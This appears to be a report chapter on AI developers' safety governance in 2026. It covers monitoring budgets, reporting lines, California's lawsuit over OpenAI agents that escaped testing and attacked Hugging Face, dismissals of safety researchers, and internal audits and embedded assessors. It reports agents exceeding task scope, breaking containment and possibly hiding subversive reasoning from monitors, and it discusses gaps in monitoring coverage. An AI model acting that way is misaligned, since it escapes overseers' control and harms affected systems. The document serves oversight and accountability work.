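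The words "to date" also made the promise smaller than it sounded. Suppose a company has 50,000 processors and promises a fifth of them, or 10,000, to safety research. If it later has 400,000 processors, it can keep its promise with 2.5% of them. A company that promises compute over four years can also hold back most of it until the last year. A more useful commitment would set a share of current compute for each quarter and require someone outside the research leadership to report whether the team received it.

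Research that is not a company's main priority can lose out on resources even if nobody formally refuses it. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* quotes an unnamed former senior employee who felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets" because it was so difficult to direct resources to other research. This is one person's view and was not specifically about safety. Sam Altman has since said that OpenAI shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but the remark, quoted by Mowshowitz, gives no figure to check.

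Compute for monitoring may be easier to protect than compute for alignment research. When a company won't run a job without monitoring, managers can't easily postpone the monitoring, and the compute set aside for it grows with the job. Alignment research has to compete with other work each time managers allocate compute.

### Who pays for 200 hours of monitoring

Suppose one of ten equal teams at a company uses 1,000 processor-hours for inference, and monitoring that inference takes another 200. The company has to choose whose compute budget covers the 200 hours, and its choice affects how people behave.

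| Who pays | What this team pays for its own monitoring | What this encourages |
|---|---|---|
| The team | 200 hours | Less wasteful inference, but also a preference for work that needs no monitoring |
| The central safety function | Nothing | More inference by the teams, with pressure to monitor it less thoroughly |
| All ten teams equally | 20 hours | Acceptance of monitoring, but little reason to economise |

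If monitoring comes out of the team's fixed budget of 1,000 hours, the team can run about 833 hours of inference and use the other 167 for monitoring. Switching to a weaker model that needs no monitoring would let it use all 1,000 hours for inference. The company may welcome the switch if the weaker model is also safer, but it will be less pleased if the team splits up its work or describes it differently to avoid the requirement.

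If the central safety function covers monitoring for all ten teams from its own budget, it needs 2,000 hours, rising to 4,000 when the teams double their inference. Without a larger budget, it can fully monitor only half the work or examine all of it less carefully. It may also have to take hours from its own research, so the teams' growth would reduce the company's safety work.

Taking the compute for monitoring equally from all teams avoids this problem because the company sets it aside before dividing its budget. But each team gives up only a tenth of the compute that its own extra monitoring uses, so it has little reason to stop running thousands of agents that achieve nothing. A team that runs no agents also gives up compute to monitor the other teams' agents.

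A fixed charge for all agent inference, whether monitored or not, would remove the financial incentive to avoid monitoring. The safety function could then decide which jobs to examine closely without changing any team's bill. Teams doing harmless work would pay for some monitoring they don't need, which seems reasonable if the charge is modest. But as with internal charges in banks, paying must not entitle a team to ignore a limit.

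An OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that monitoring costs are part of internal research and that customers will not pay them, according to The Next Web. This leaves open which internal budget will cover them. A company that wants thorough monitoring should decide this before the next processor shortage, when every team will have good reason to argue that another team should pay.

### What a compute record leaves out

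A compute record can show how many processor-hours a job used and which team ran it, but it doesn't show what the work was for. A thousand hours of solving mathematics problems can look the same in the record as a thousand hours of searching for flaws in software. A linked safety case should describe the purpose, but the work may have changed since somebody approved the case.

Processor-hours also don't measure what an agent is permitted to do. An agent that runs for ten hours with administrator access may be far more dangerous than one that runs for 10,000 hours in a sealed sandbox. This matters most once employees begin to use a model for everyday work. The Chinese technology site IT之家, citing OpenAI's November post, reports that employees can then connect the model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. The central function therefore has to match the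 compute record with a current list of what each agent may access.

Work on outside clouds may not appear in the record. A team might rent processors from another provider or use another company's model, and a stop order to its own company's inference engines would affect neither. An agent running on the company's own cluster can also do most of its damage elsewhere, as the July agents did in a customer's application on Modal. The cluster's records would show the hours of inference but not what happened to the application. For a more complete record, the central function would also need the bills from outside providers and a list of the accounts that the company's teams and agents can use there.

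## Reporting lines and risk culture at AI developers in 2026

OpenAI's Control Room can cut off a research job within 35 seconds once a person or a monitor triggers the shutdown. A company's reporting lines determine who may order a shutdown and who can refuse to let the work start. Its risk culture affects whether those people hear about a problem in time. By late 2026 OpenAI had described its formal roles in some detail, but the evidence on risk culture across the industry was mostly allegations, company statements and accounts from former staff.

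### Who can block a model or a training run

At OpenAI, leadership decides on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions under the *Preparedness Framework*. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit at the top of the group, so it can in principle review every company below the Foundation. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, suggested that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, might have one of the most important jobs in the technology industry.

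OpenAI must have an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. This requirement was part of the agreement under which California cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. A review of each model can still miss a research team that connects an approved model to something new.

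In November OpenAI described two safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the results, so some models can presumably move to the next stage without the group's review.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC, an American company, responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's Code of Practice. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The framework covers released models, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. The Irish directors could therefore know a lot about a released model but very little about what research teams in California are doing with the next one.

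The framework also lists employee escalation among the ways OpenAI may learn of a safety incident, and describes how staff then judge its severity and notify the right teams. OpenAI therefore had a written reporting route at about the time when one team saw the agents' message board but the information did not reach the company's leaders.

Anthropic's 2025 policy gave these decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. In 2024 the company had given the latter role to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. A head of science understands the experiments better than almost anyone, but he would also be checking work he is responsible for.

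In August 2026, Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Fortune (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and Gemini development, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Fortune later reported (2026) that staff in London wondered whether Hassabis would keep any real influence and whether power was moving to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. This kind of uncertainty affects safety reporting because staff tend to take concerns to the person they think can act on them.

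| Developer | Who decides | Who oversees them | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board | The whole group |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | Board of directors | The whole company |
| Google | The head of Google DeepMind for daily operations, with safety reviews by bodies such as the AGI Safety Council | Google's chief executive | One division of Google |

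Meta, Microsoft and xAI have also published safety policies, and METR found some form of accountability in each. Under Meta's 2025 policy, a leadership team decided whether to release a model. Under Microsoft's, the executives in charge of its AI governance programme decided. In its 2025 policy, xAI planned to name an owner for each risk. A risk owner may not have the power to stop a training run, and a release decision comes too late to affect internal use.

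The executives who make these decisions are usually also responsible for the company's growth. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in how the UK regulates AI, including controls on internal deployment and a power to stop. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would let regulators block internal training or deployment. Until such a law exists, a safety team overruled by company leadership can usually appeal only to the board.

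### Google moves its responsibility staff

In late August 2026, three weeks after the leadership change at Google DeepMind, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving about 90 people from DeepMind's AI responsibility unit to Google's own global affairs division, which runs lobbying and public policy. The Journal's reporter, Erin Woo, had seen the internal email announcing the move.

DeepMind's AI responsibility team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how chatbots affect the people who use them. Staff told managers that moving the team would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Some asked to join research groups instead. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over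 AI safety* also reports a fear that the team would become worse at detecting threats.

Google had made the opposite move two years earlier. In April 2024 it transferred its Responsible AI teams from Google Research to DeepMind to "be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as quoted in Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. At the same time, it moved some other responsibility teams into a central Trust and Safety team and increased spending there on AI testing. Google thus used both designs in 2024, and its reason for placing staff near the model builders is very similar to the staff's objection to leaving in 2026.

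There is a reasonable case for the 2026 move. Kavukcuoglu is responsible for building Gemini models, so he has a reason to want risk tests to finish quickly and with good results. Once the testers belong to another division, he no longer controls their budget or promotions. A division outside the laboratory could also compare risks across Google's products, which is harder for a team that sees itself as part of one research group.

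But the testers need independence from the company's political interests as well as from the model builders, and the new division seems a poor choice for that. Suppose they find that a new model would give real help to someone making a biological weapon, while their colleagues in the division are telling legislators that the industry needs no new rules. The head of the division then has a reason to want a milder finding. A central risk office with no lobbying duties would avoid this conflict.

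The move may also make disputes slower to settle. When the testers and the Gemini developers worked in one laboratory, its head could settle an argument between them. Now the first manager above both groups is presumably Pichai, Google's chief executive. The most serious disputes should probably reach him anyway, but a tester who needs another week with a model, or an early copy of it, is unlikely to take that request to him.

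How much harm the move does depends on the testers' access and authority, which an organisation chart doesn't show. If they still receive early versions of each model, can read the Gemini teams' plans and can delay internal use until they finish testing, they may have gained independence and lost little. If they get a model only when it is nearly ready for release, Google's own researchers may already have been using it for months. The staff could be wrong about the harm they fear, but they know from experience what they need to see.

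A recent episode gives some reason for concern about employees' access to senior people. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, had tried to stop the company from selling AI to the Pentagon without limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. His account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, describes how he sent CEO Demis Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract wording and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior people gave it a first review, but the senior staff never replied. A few weeks later Google signed a deal with the Pentagon, which Turner learned about from a group chat.

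This is one man's account of a contract dispute, so it does not show how Google handles a dangerous test result. But in it, a concern reached the top of the laboratory and then stalled with people who had no obligation to answer. A rule requiring senior staff to reply with reasons within a set time would not have forced Google to accept Turner's proposal, but he would have learned that he had lost while he could still appeal.

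### Central and embedded safety staff

The best argument for embedding safety staff in a research team is that they hear about an experiment before anyone has written it up for review. A training environment is easier to change at that stage, because the team has not yet used a month of compute on it. Embedded staff also know what normal activity looks like. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and someone who worked on those runs every day was much more likely to notice this than a reviewer who saw only a summary.

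Trust also matters because researchers may tell a colleague about a small failure that they wouldn't formally report. The 2008 comparison of banks also favoured risk staff who were in close contact with the business.

Staff in a central risk function don't need a good review from the person whose project they want to delay, whereas some of the risk managers in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office effectively did. Central staff can also connect events in separate teams. A safety engineer inside OpenAI's training team could have fully understood the message board without knowing that an unrelated project was using exposed Hugging Face credentials.

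The choice between embedded and central risk staff can be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company faces 20 serious risks in a year, 15 of which arise inside one team and five only from several teams together. Embedded staff find 80% of the single-team risks and 20% of the cross-team risks, while central staff find 40% and 60%.

| Who is looking | Found within one team, of 15 | Found across teams, of 5 | Total |
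|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded staff only | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Central staff only | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Both | 13.2 | 3.4 | 16.6 |

Embedded staff look better if the company counts how many risks each group finds, but they miss four of the five risks that involve several teams, which may well be the most serious. The combined figures for both groups are based on the assumption that one group's misses are unrelated to the other's. If both groups rely on the same monitor or test, the benefit of having both will be smaller.

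A company can also close a safety team by embedding its members in other teams. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in 2024 and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. By then, eight people known for their concern about safety had recently left the company. OpenAI later broke up its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated mission, and moved the seven members to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports. Their former leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. The members may each do useful work in their new teams, but nobody now has the job of speaking for all of them.

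Central posts can also be fragile. In August 2026, OpenAI's head of safety, head of ethics and chief futurist all announced their departures in the same week, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). This was about a month after the Hugging Face break-in, while the company was still deciding which research could restart. The timing doesn't show why they left, but staff who had built a relationship with one of them would have had to find someone else to raise concerns with.

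### Two reporting lines

Many organisations combine the two designs by giving one person two managers. A safety specialist might sit with the reinforcement learning team and take daily direction from its research lead, while the head of safety sets her pay and hears her objections. She would know the team's work and could still displease the research lead without risking her pay.

The opposite arrangement, which Wells Fargo had in its retail division, looks almost the same on an organization chart but is much weaker. An AI developer can test its own arrangement by asking who would decide whether to promote the specialist in a year when she had delayed the team's most important run.

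With two managers, the company also needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose the research lead wants a run to continue and the head of safety wants it paused. If the run continues until somebody more senior decides, the research lead gets their way in the meantime, which may be long enough for agents to do damage. If it pauses, the head of safety can hold up research without persuading anyone. Pausing seems right for a possible breach of containment, provided that someone has to settle the matter within hours. The run can reasonably continue during a dispute about the wording of a risk assessment.

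To some extent, developers already bring together people who know different parts of the work, as OpenAI does in its Safety Advisory Group. The risk is that each member of such a group knows one part and nobody's main job is to study how the parts combine.

In late 2026, Anthropic assigned dozens of technical employees, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and then began moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports that these include some senior team leaders. Transferred staff bring knowledge that a central safety team rarely has. But if they expect to return to their old teams in a few months, they may hesitate to make enemies there.

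Google could use a mixed design without reversing its decision. The 90 staff could keep a manager outside DeepMind while sitting with the Gemini teams and having a written right to early models and plans. They would still need protection from the lobbying side of their new division, perhaps through a direct line to a board committee. This arrangement would put little burden on Google and would answer most of the staff's objections.

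### What California alleges about OpenAI's culture

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. In a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blamed the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

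In the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, California alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke consumer protection law, partly by misleading people about how safely it tested its models. The state wants financial penalties and a court order requiring safe development and testing, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

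Bonta's lawsuit shows what the state thinks it can prove. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) points out that no court has tested its claims. Bonta also has a political interest in looking tough on OpenAI, because he helped approve its restructuring a year earlier.

California claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about what happened. The state also describes the Hugging Face attack as one of at least 80 "cyber incidents". TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* gives the figure as more than 80. How serious the figure is depends heavily on what the state counted, because a loss of control might be a minor event inside a sandbox, whereas a cyber incident suggests harm to a computer system.

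The count also has no denominator, so readers can't tell whether the 80 incidents came from a thousand test runs or a million. A company that searches its records thoroughly will also find more incidents than one that doesn't.

Knowing when people learned of each incident would be more useful for judging OpenAI's culture. If staff reported most of the 80 incidents to a central team on the day they happened, that would suggest that internal reporting worked and that the company accepted too much risk anyway. If investigators found most of them only after July, the company would have had a problem with detection or reporting, but its leaders would have had less chance to act.

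California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA. These are different failures, because people who ignore a sign have received it and decided to carry on, while people who miss it may never have seen it. OpenAI's own reports show that some staff saw signs and that the leaders responding in July did not know about all of them. The reports do not show that executives knew the agents had escaped and chose growth over stopping them.

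The best public evidence for the state's claim about culture is probably the newspaper account of two employees who emailed executives about gaps in monitoring. If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to obtain those emails, the on-call staff's notes from June, and their testimony about why they let the evaluation continue. A judgment could then confirm some of these allegations, though a settlement might leave them unproven.

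OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand its models' behaviour, published a technical report and an independent one, and notified the organisations affected. He objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has found.

If Anthropic, Google and Meta had incidents similar to OpenAI's, a shared cause, such as rapidly improving agents in badly isolated tests, probably explains part of what happened. But the companies also share commercial pressure, and the behaviour of other companies' models cannot explain why OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June.

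The two sides also disagree about how well OpenAI has cooperated. The complaint describes the company's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to do so. A company's caution with an opponent's lawyers is weak evidence of how its engineers talk to their managers.

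OpenAI changed one relevant rule before the lawsuit. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing incidents, which said it would favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". With an equivalent rule for internal reports, a central team might have learned of the May observation within days.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He writes that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

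The three describe different reasons for their dismissals. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak was told it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but he was given no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes he was really fired because he had spent months warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company thought he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

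OpenAI responded on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company gave no details and said that it generally keeps such matters private.

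Wiblin thinks the stated reasons are weak and probably a pretext, partly because they differed among the people OpenAI dismissed in simultaneous meetings. He also mentions Wall Street Journal reporting that the dismissals grew out of a leak investigation. That could also explain the different reasons, since an investigation of one leak could find that three people had each done something different. Without the evidence, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI punished a serious breach or used a minor one to remove critics.

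Both sides agree that the dispute concerned what the researchers shared and with whom, and at least two of them had outside contact as part of their work. In their published letter, the three say that Balesni worked on cross-company commitments to preserve monitoring and removed sensitive details before sharing material. An employee in a job like that works every day near the limits of what he may say. He needs those limits in writing, and preferably someone he can ask before he sends anything.

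The warnings about monitoring had reached OpenAI's leaders. Its chief scientist had written about the same problem, and in its statement the company agrees with the letter that the whole industry needs to preserve the ability to monitor models. Upward reporting seems to have worked well enough on this subject. The disagreement is about what happened to the people who raised the warnings.

How a dismissal affects other staff depends mainly on why they think it happened. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the researchers fear the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The researchers are in a dispute with the company, and nobody has published a survey that could confirm their fear.

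Even a moderate drop in teams' willingness to report could weaken a central risk function's ability to spot patterns. Suppose five teams each see one part of a pattern, and the central function recognises it if at least three report. If each team has an independent 80% chance of reporting, the central function recognises the pattern about 94% of the time. If that chance falls to 50%, it recognises the pattern half the time. Managers would still receive plenty of reports and might not notice anything wrong.

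A company needs to be able to dismiss a safety researcher who leaks secrets. OpenAI could keep that power and reassure its staff by giving each person written reasons and letting the Safety and Security Committee examine the evidence in private. The three addressed their letter to that committee, among others, which was sensible because the committee oversees the managers who made the decision.

### What staff may say to outsiders

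Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI signed agreements for outside assessment with METR and three other organisations in November, so it did not cut METR off.

The new programme limits conversations with staff. Apollo Research, another of the four, can speak freely to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches them, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors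 can ask to speak to more people and that it has a process for commenting on what they learn informally.

These limits protect trade secrets. They would matter little to an engineer explaining how a sandbox works, but a great deal to one whose manager has ignored a warning, because the company would learn about the conversation before it properly began. California's law gives employees with certain safety duties an anonymous internal channel, but an engineer who has lost confidence in the company may not want to use that either.

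Google DeepMind's employment contracts include a non-disparagement clause that bars employees from criticising the company after they leave, and staff have asked managers to remove it. The clause is broader than ordinary confidentiality terms, which protect secrets, because it can cover criticism based entirely on public facts.

Google told The Washington Post that it did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left, and that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. It has begun to omit the clause from new contracts but has not changed the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. An anonymous employee said that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

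If Google means what it says, it would lose almost nothing by removing the clause from the old contracts. A researcher deciding whether to speak can't be sure that a later manager will keep an informal promise. The clause is only indirect evidence about warnings inside Google, because staff may speak bluntly to their managers and stay silent in public. It is still relevant because a manager has more reason to answer an employee who could credibly take the matter elsewhere.

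### When people stopped work

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best evidence that an unwelcome result can reach senior executives. The company gave up a planned release after finding that the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. Someone had to produce that result, report it, and persuade executives to accept the commercial cost. However, withholding a model from customers doesn't by itself stop employees from using it.

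Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next frontier model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Mathur reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial when leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If a company's lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it.

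This is good evidence that Anthropic's leadership will give something up for safety, which is the FSB's "tone from the top" indicator. It is weaker evidence on whether warnings reach leadership, because by Amodei's account the decision did not begin with a warning. The company did find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and staff had to report those to someone. But a defect found by an automated search is much easier to report than a colleague's bad decision.

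Employees at both companies have also questioned whether their most advanced unreleased models are safe, and some have asked whether training should continue. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* attributes this to sources who spoke to Axios. This could be a healthy sign, since people inside the companies are evidently debating these questions, but some of them may have spoken to a journalist because the internal debate was making no progress.

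In the pauses with the clearest public record, senior people made the decision or a security team was already responding to a serious breach. There is much less evidence of ordinary engineers stopping another team's run only because something looked odd. OpenAI's on-call staff could have done so on 27 June but did not. Under the company's new 30-minute rule, they should now pause a run if they are unsure. How managers treat the first few engineers who pause an expensive run for a false alarm will show those engineers and their colleagues whether such pauses are welcome.

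## Internal audit and outside assessors, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI says that it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, but this claim comes from the people who run the monitoring. The board depends on the same people, so someone else has to check. At banks, internal auditors do this, and outside auditors and supervisors check again. There is no public evidence that any AI developer has an internal audit function covering its frontier safety controls. Outside assessors began working inside developers in 2026, but most of their work covers selected models or training runs.

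### What internal auditors would examine

A December 2025 paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divides the auditors' work into three levels.

A model-level audit checks the evidence about the model itself, such as whether a test for dangerous abilities reflects what the model can do. It comes closest to the source of the danger, but it needs scarce specialists and can delay a release. Its findings also go out of date quickly as people discover new ways around the model's safeguards.

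System-level audits cover access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response in live operation. Auditors check whether the logs capture the relevant activity, whether alerts lead to action, and whether responders can contain a problem. Much of this work is familiar to IT auditors. These audits can't show how often a model would misbehave.

A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions, whether warnings reach them, and whether the company keeps its published commitments. It is cheap and its findings stay valid the longest, but a company with good paperwork and poor controls could pass. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, yet left known weaknesses unpatched.

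The system level matters most for a central safety function. Suppose a safety team reports that it monitors every agent job that can use tools. An auditor who checks this against the monitoring log will find nothing wrong, because jobs the monitor missed do not appear in it. The auditor needs a list from another source, such as the cluster's record of which jobs used processors. If the cluster ran 4,000 such agent jobs in a week and the log lists 3,700, the auditor can ask which teams ran the other 300. The auditor could also plant harmless imitations of bad behaviour and time how long a person takes to respond.

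### How often to audit

Auditors normally work from an annual plan that the board approves. The IIA's standards require a new risk assessment for the plan at least annually, and its guidance recommends a quarterly review. In most industries, auditors examine high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two to three years.

The paper cites an estimate that a major model appears about every 110 days, so three could come out between one annual audit and the next. It therefore suggests varying the frequency by type of work.

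| Frequency | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | Governance and stable controls | Findings may be out of date within months |
| Twice a year or quarterly | Model tests and fast-changing controls, especially after a serious incident | Takes a lot of the audited teams' time |
| Unscheduled, lasting six to eight weeks | Unexpected events, such as a deployment without the required approval | Gives limited assurance and interrupts people who are already busy with the problem |
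| Continuous and automated | Logs, access and monitoring | Costs a lot to build, and the audit software needs checking too |

Continuous auditing seems best suited to agents' permissions, which can change within hours. Even the fast unscheduled review would have taken far longer than the two weeks between OpenAI's restart on 7 July and its discovery of the Hugging Face break-in. An audit could have revealed months earlier that nobody was monitoring those evaluations, but auditing is too slow to detect agents' misbehavior as it happens.

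### The chief audit executive and access to secrets

A chief audit executive would run the function and report directly to the board. The paper compares three ways of staffing it and favours a mixed team, in which the chief audit executive and some employees bring in outside specialists when needed.

Auditors employed by the company know its systems and can work without sending secrets outside, but outsiders may doubt their independence. Those recruited from a safety team could also end up checking controls they had designed. Hiring an outside firm is quicker than building an internal team and looks more independent, but the firm knows less about how the company works. The British bank Monzo started with fully outsourced auditors in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

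A mixed team also allows tiered access to evidence. Organisation charts and board minutes are the least sensitive, and according to the paper there is little reason to restrict them. Descriptions of how controls work are more sensitive, followed by interviews and incident records, then technical material such as logs and model weights. The company could limit the most sensitive evidence to its own auditors, or to the chief audit executive alone. Outside specialists would rely on checked answers to structured questions, or inspect some material for a limited time under supervision.

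Each restriction limits what the auditors can conclude. Without interviews and incident records, they can say that a control looks well designed but not that anyone uses it. Boeing had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, but only audits of actual operations showed that people systematically failed to follow them. The paper recommends that, if a company refuses access, auditors say openly that they can give only limited assurance. Letting one executive alone see the most sensitive evidence would also mean relying heavily on that person's technical judgement.

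The paper names no developer with a function like this. Schuett noted that big technology companies have internal auditors, which Google, Meta and Microsoft may be able to build on, but those auditors don't necessarily examine how research teams use unreleased models. The closest example in the paper is Anthropic's assessment, reviewed by METR, of whether its models might sabotage its work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about its assumptions and directly inspected little of the evidence behind them.

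### Outside assessors move inside

Outside evaluators have usually tested models remotely, and the developer has often controlled what they could publish. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and has access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about.

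OpenAI tried something similar from 21 July to 11 August, separately from METR's six-day study of the July incident. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and their company-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They assessed the monitoring as it stood by 21 July, so their findings don't show how well the expanded system works.

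These pilots were small, but they tested a safeguard that many teams depend on, which is closer to group-wide oversight than testing another model.

In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues suggest that such a promise should mean giving evaluators the same access as an employee doing similar risk assessments, and a reason whenever the company refuses a request. Evaluators would work continuously on internal monitoring, agents' permissions and model alignment, and publish a detailed report at least quarterly. The company could redact sensitive details but not embarrassing findings. Serious concerns would go to the board, and eventually to a government body if nobody dealt with them.

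### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are more limited. OpenAI announced them on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the main terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details of Apollo's access, and Transluce gives its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

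| Assessor | What it examines | Length | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with six people | Selected models and checkpoints (saved versions from training), relevant code and data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unknown | Samples of that run's checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records | Unknown |
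| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety cases | Findings on released models, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Unknown | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | General findings as the work proceeds |

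METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. The two have also provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and on-site facilities. Transluce has editorial control of its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so outsiders would not learn from it if one of OpenAI's tests failed on its newest internal model. The board's Safety and Security Committee would, because it receives the full, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee. Both arrangements help the people overseeing internal use. The two organisations plan a broader follow-up assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

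Goodfire studies the computations inside models, and OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its work. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The arrangement may well make training safer, but it seems more like specialist help for OpenAI's researchers than an independent check on them.

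### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assessment is the one most directly concerned with internal use. It will test four claims, in which subversion means a model covertly working against its developers' control:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

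Apollo's first report will cover training incentives, and its second will cover the other three claims. The fourth claim affects how much confidence the second and third deserve, because finding no subversion is weak evidence if a model can hide the reasoning behind such behavior.

The third claim would be hard to establish even with good access. If Apollo examined 10,000 randomly chosen agent sessions and found no attempt at subversion, it could be 95% confident that attempts occur in fewer than about three sessions in 10,000. In a million sessions, there could still be up to about 300 attempts, or about 600 if Apollo would recognise only half of those it saw. The result would also not cover any team whose work fell outside Apollo's access, which OpenAI has limited to agreed claims, specific models and set periods.

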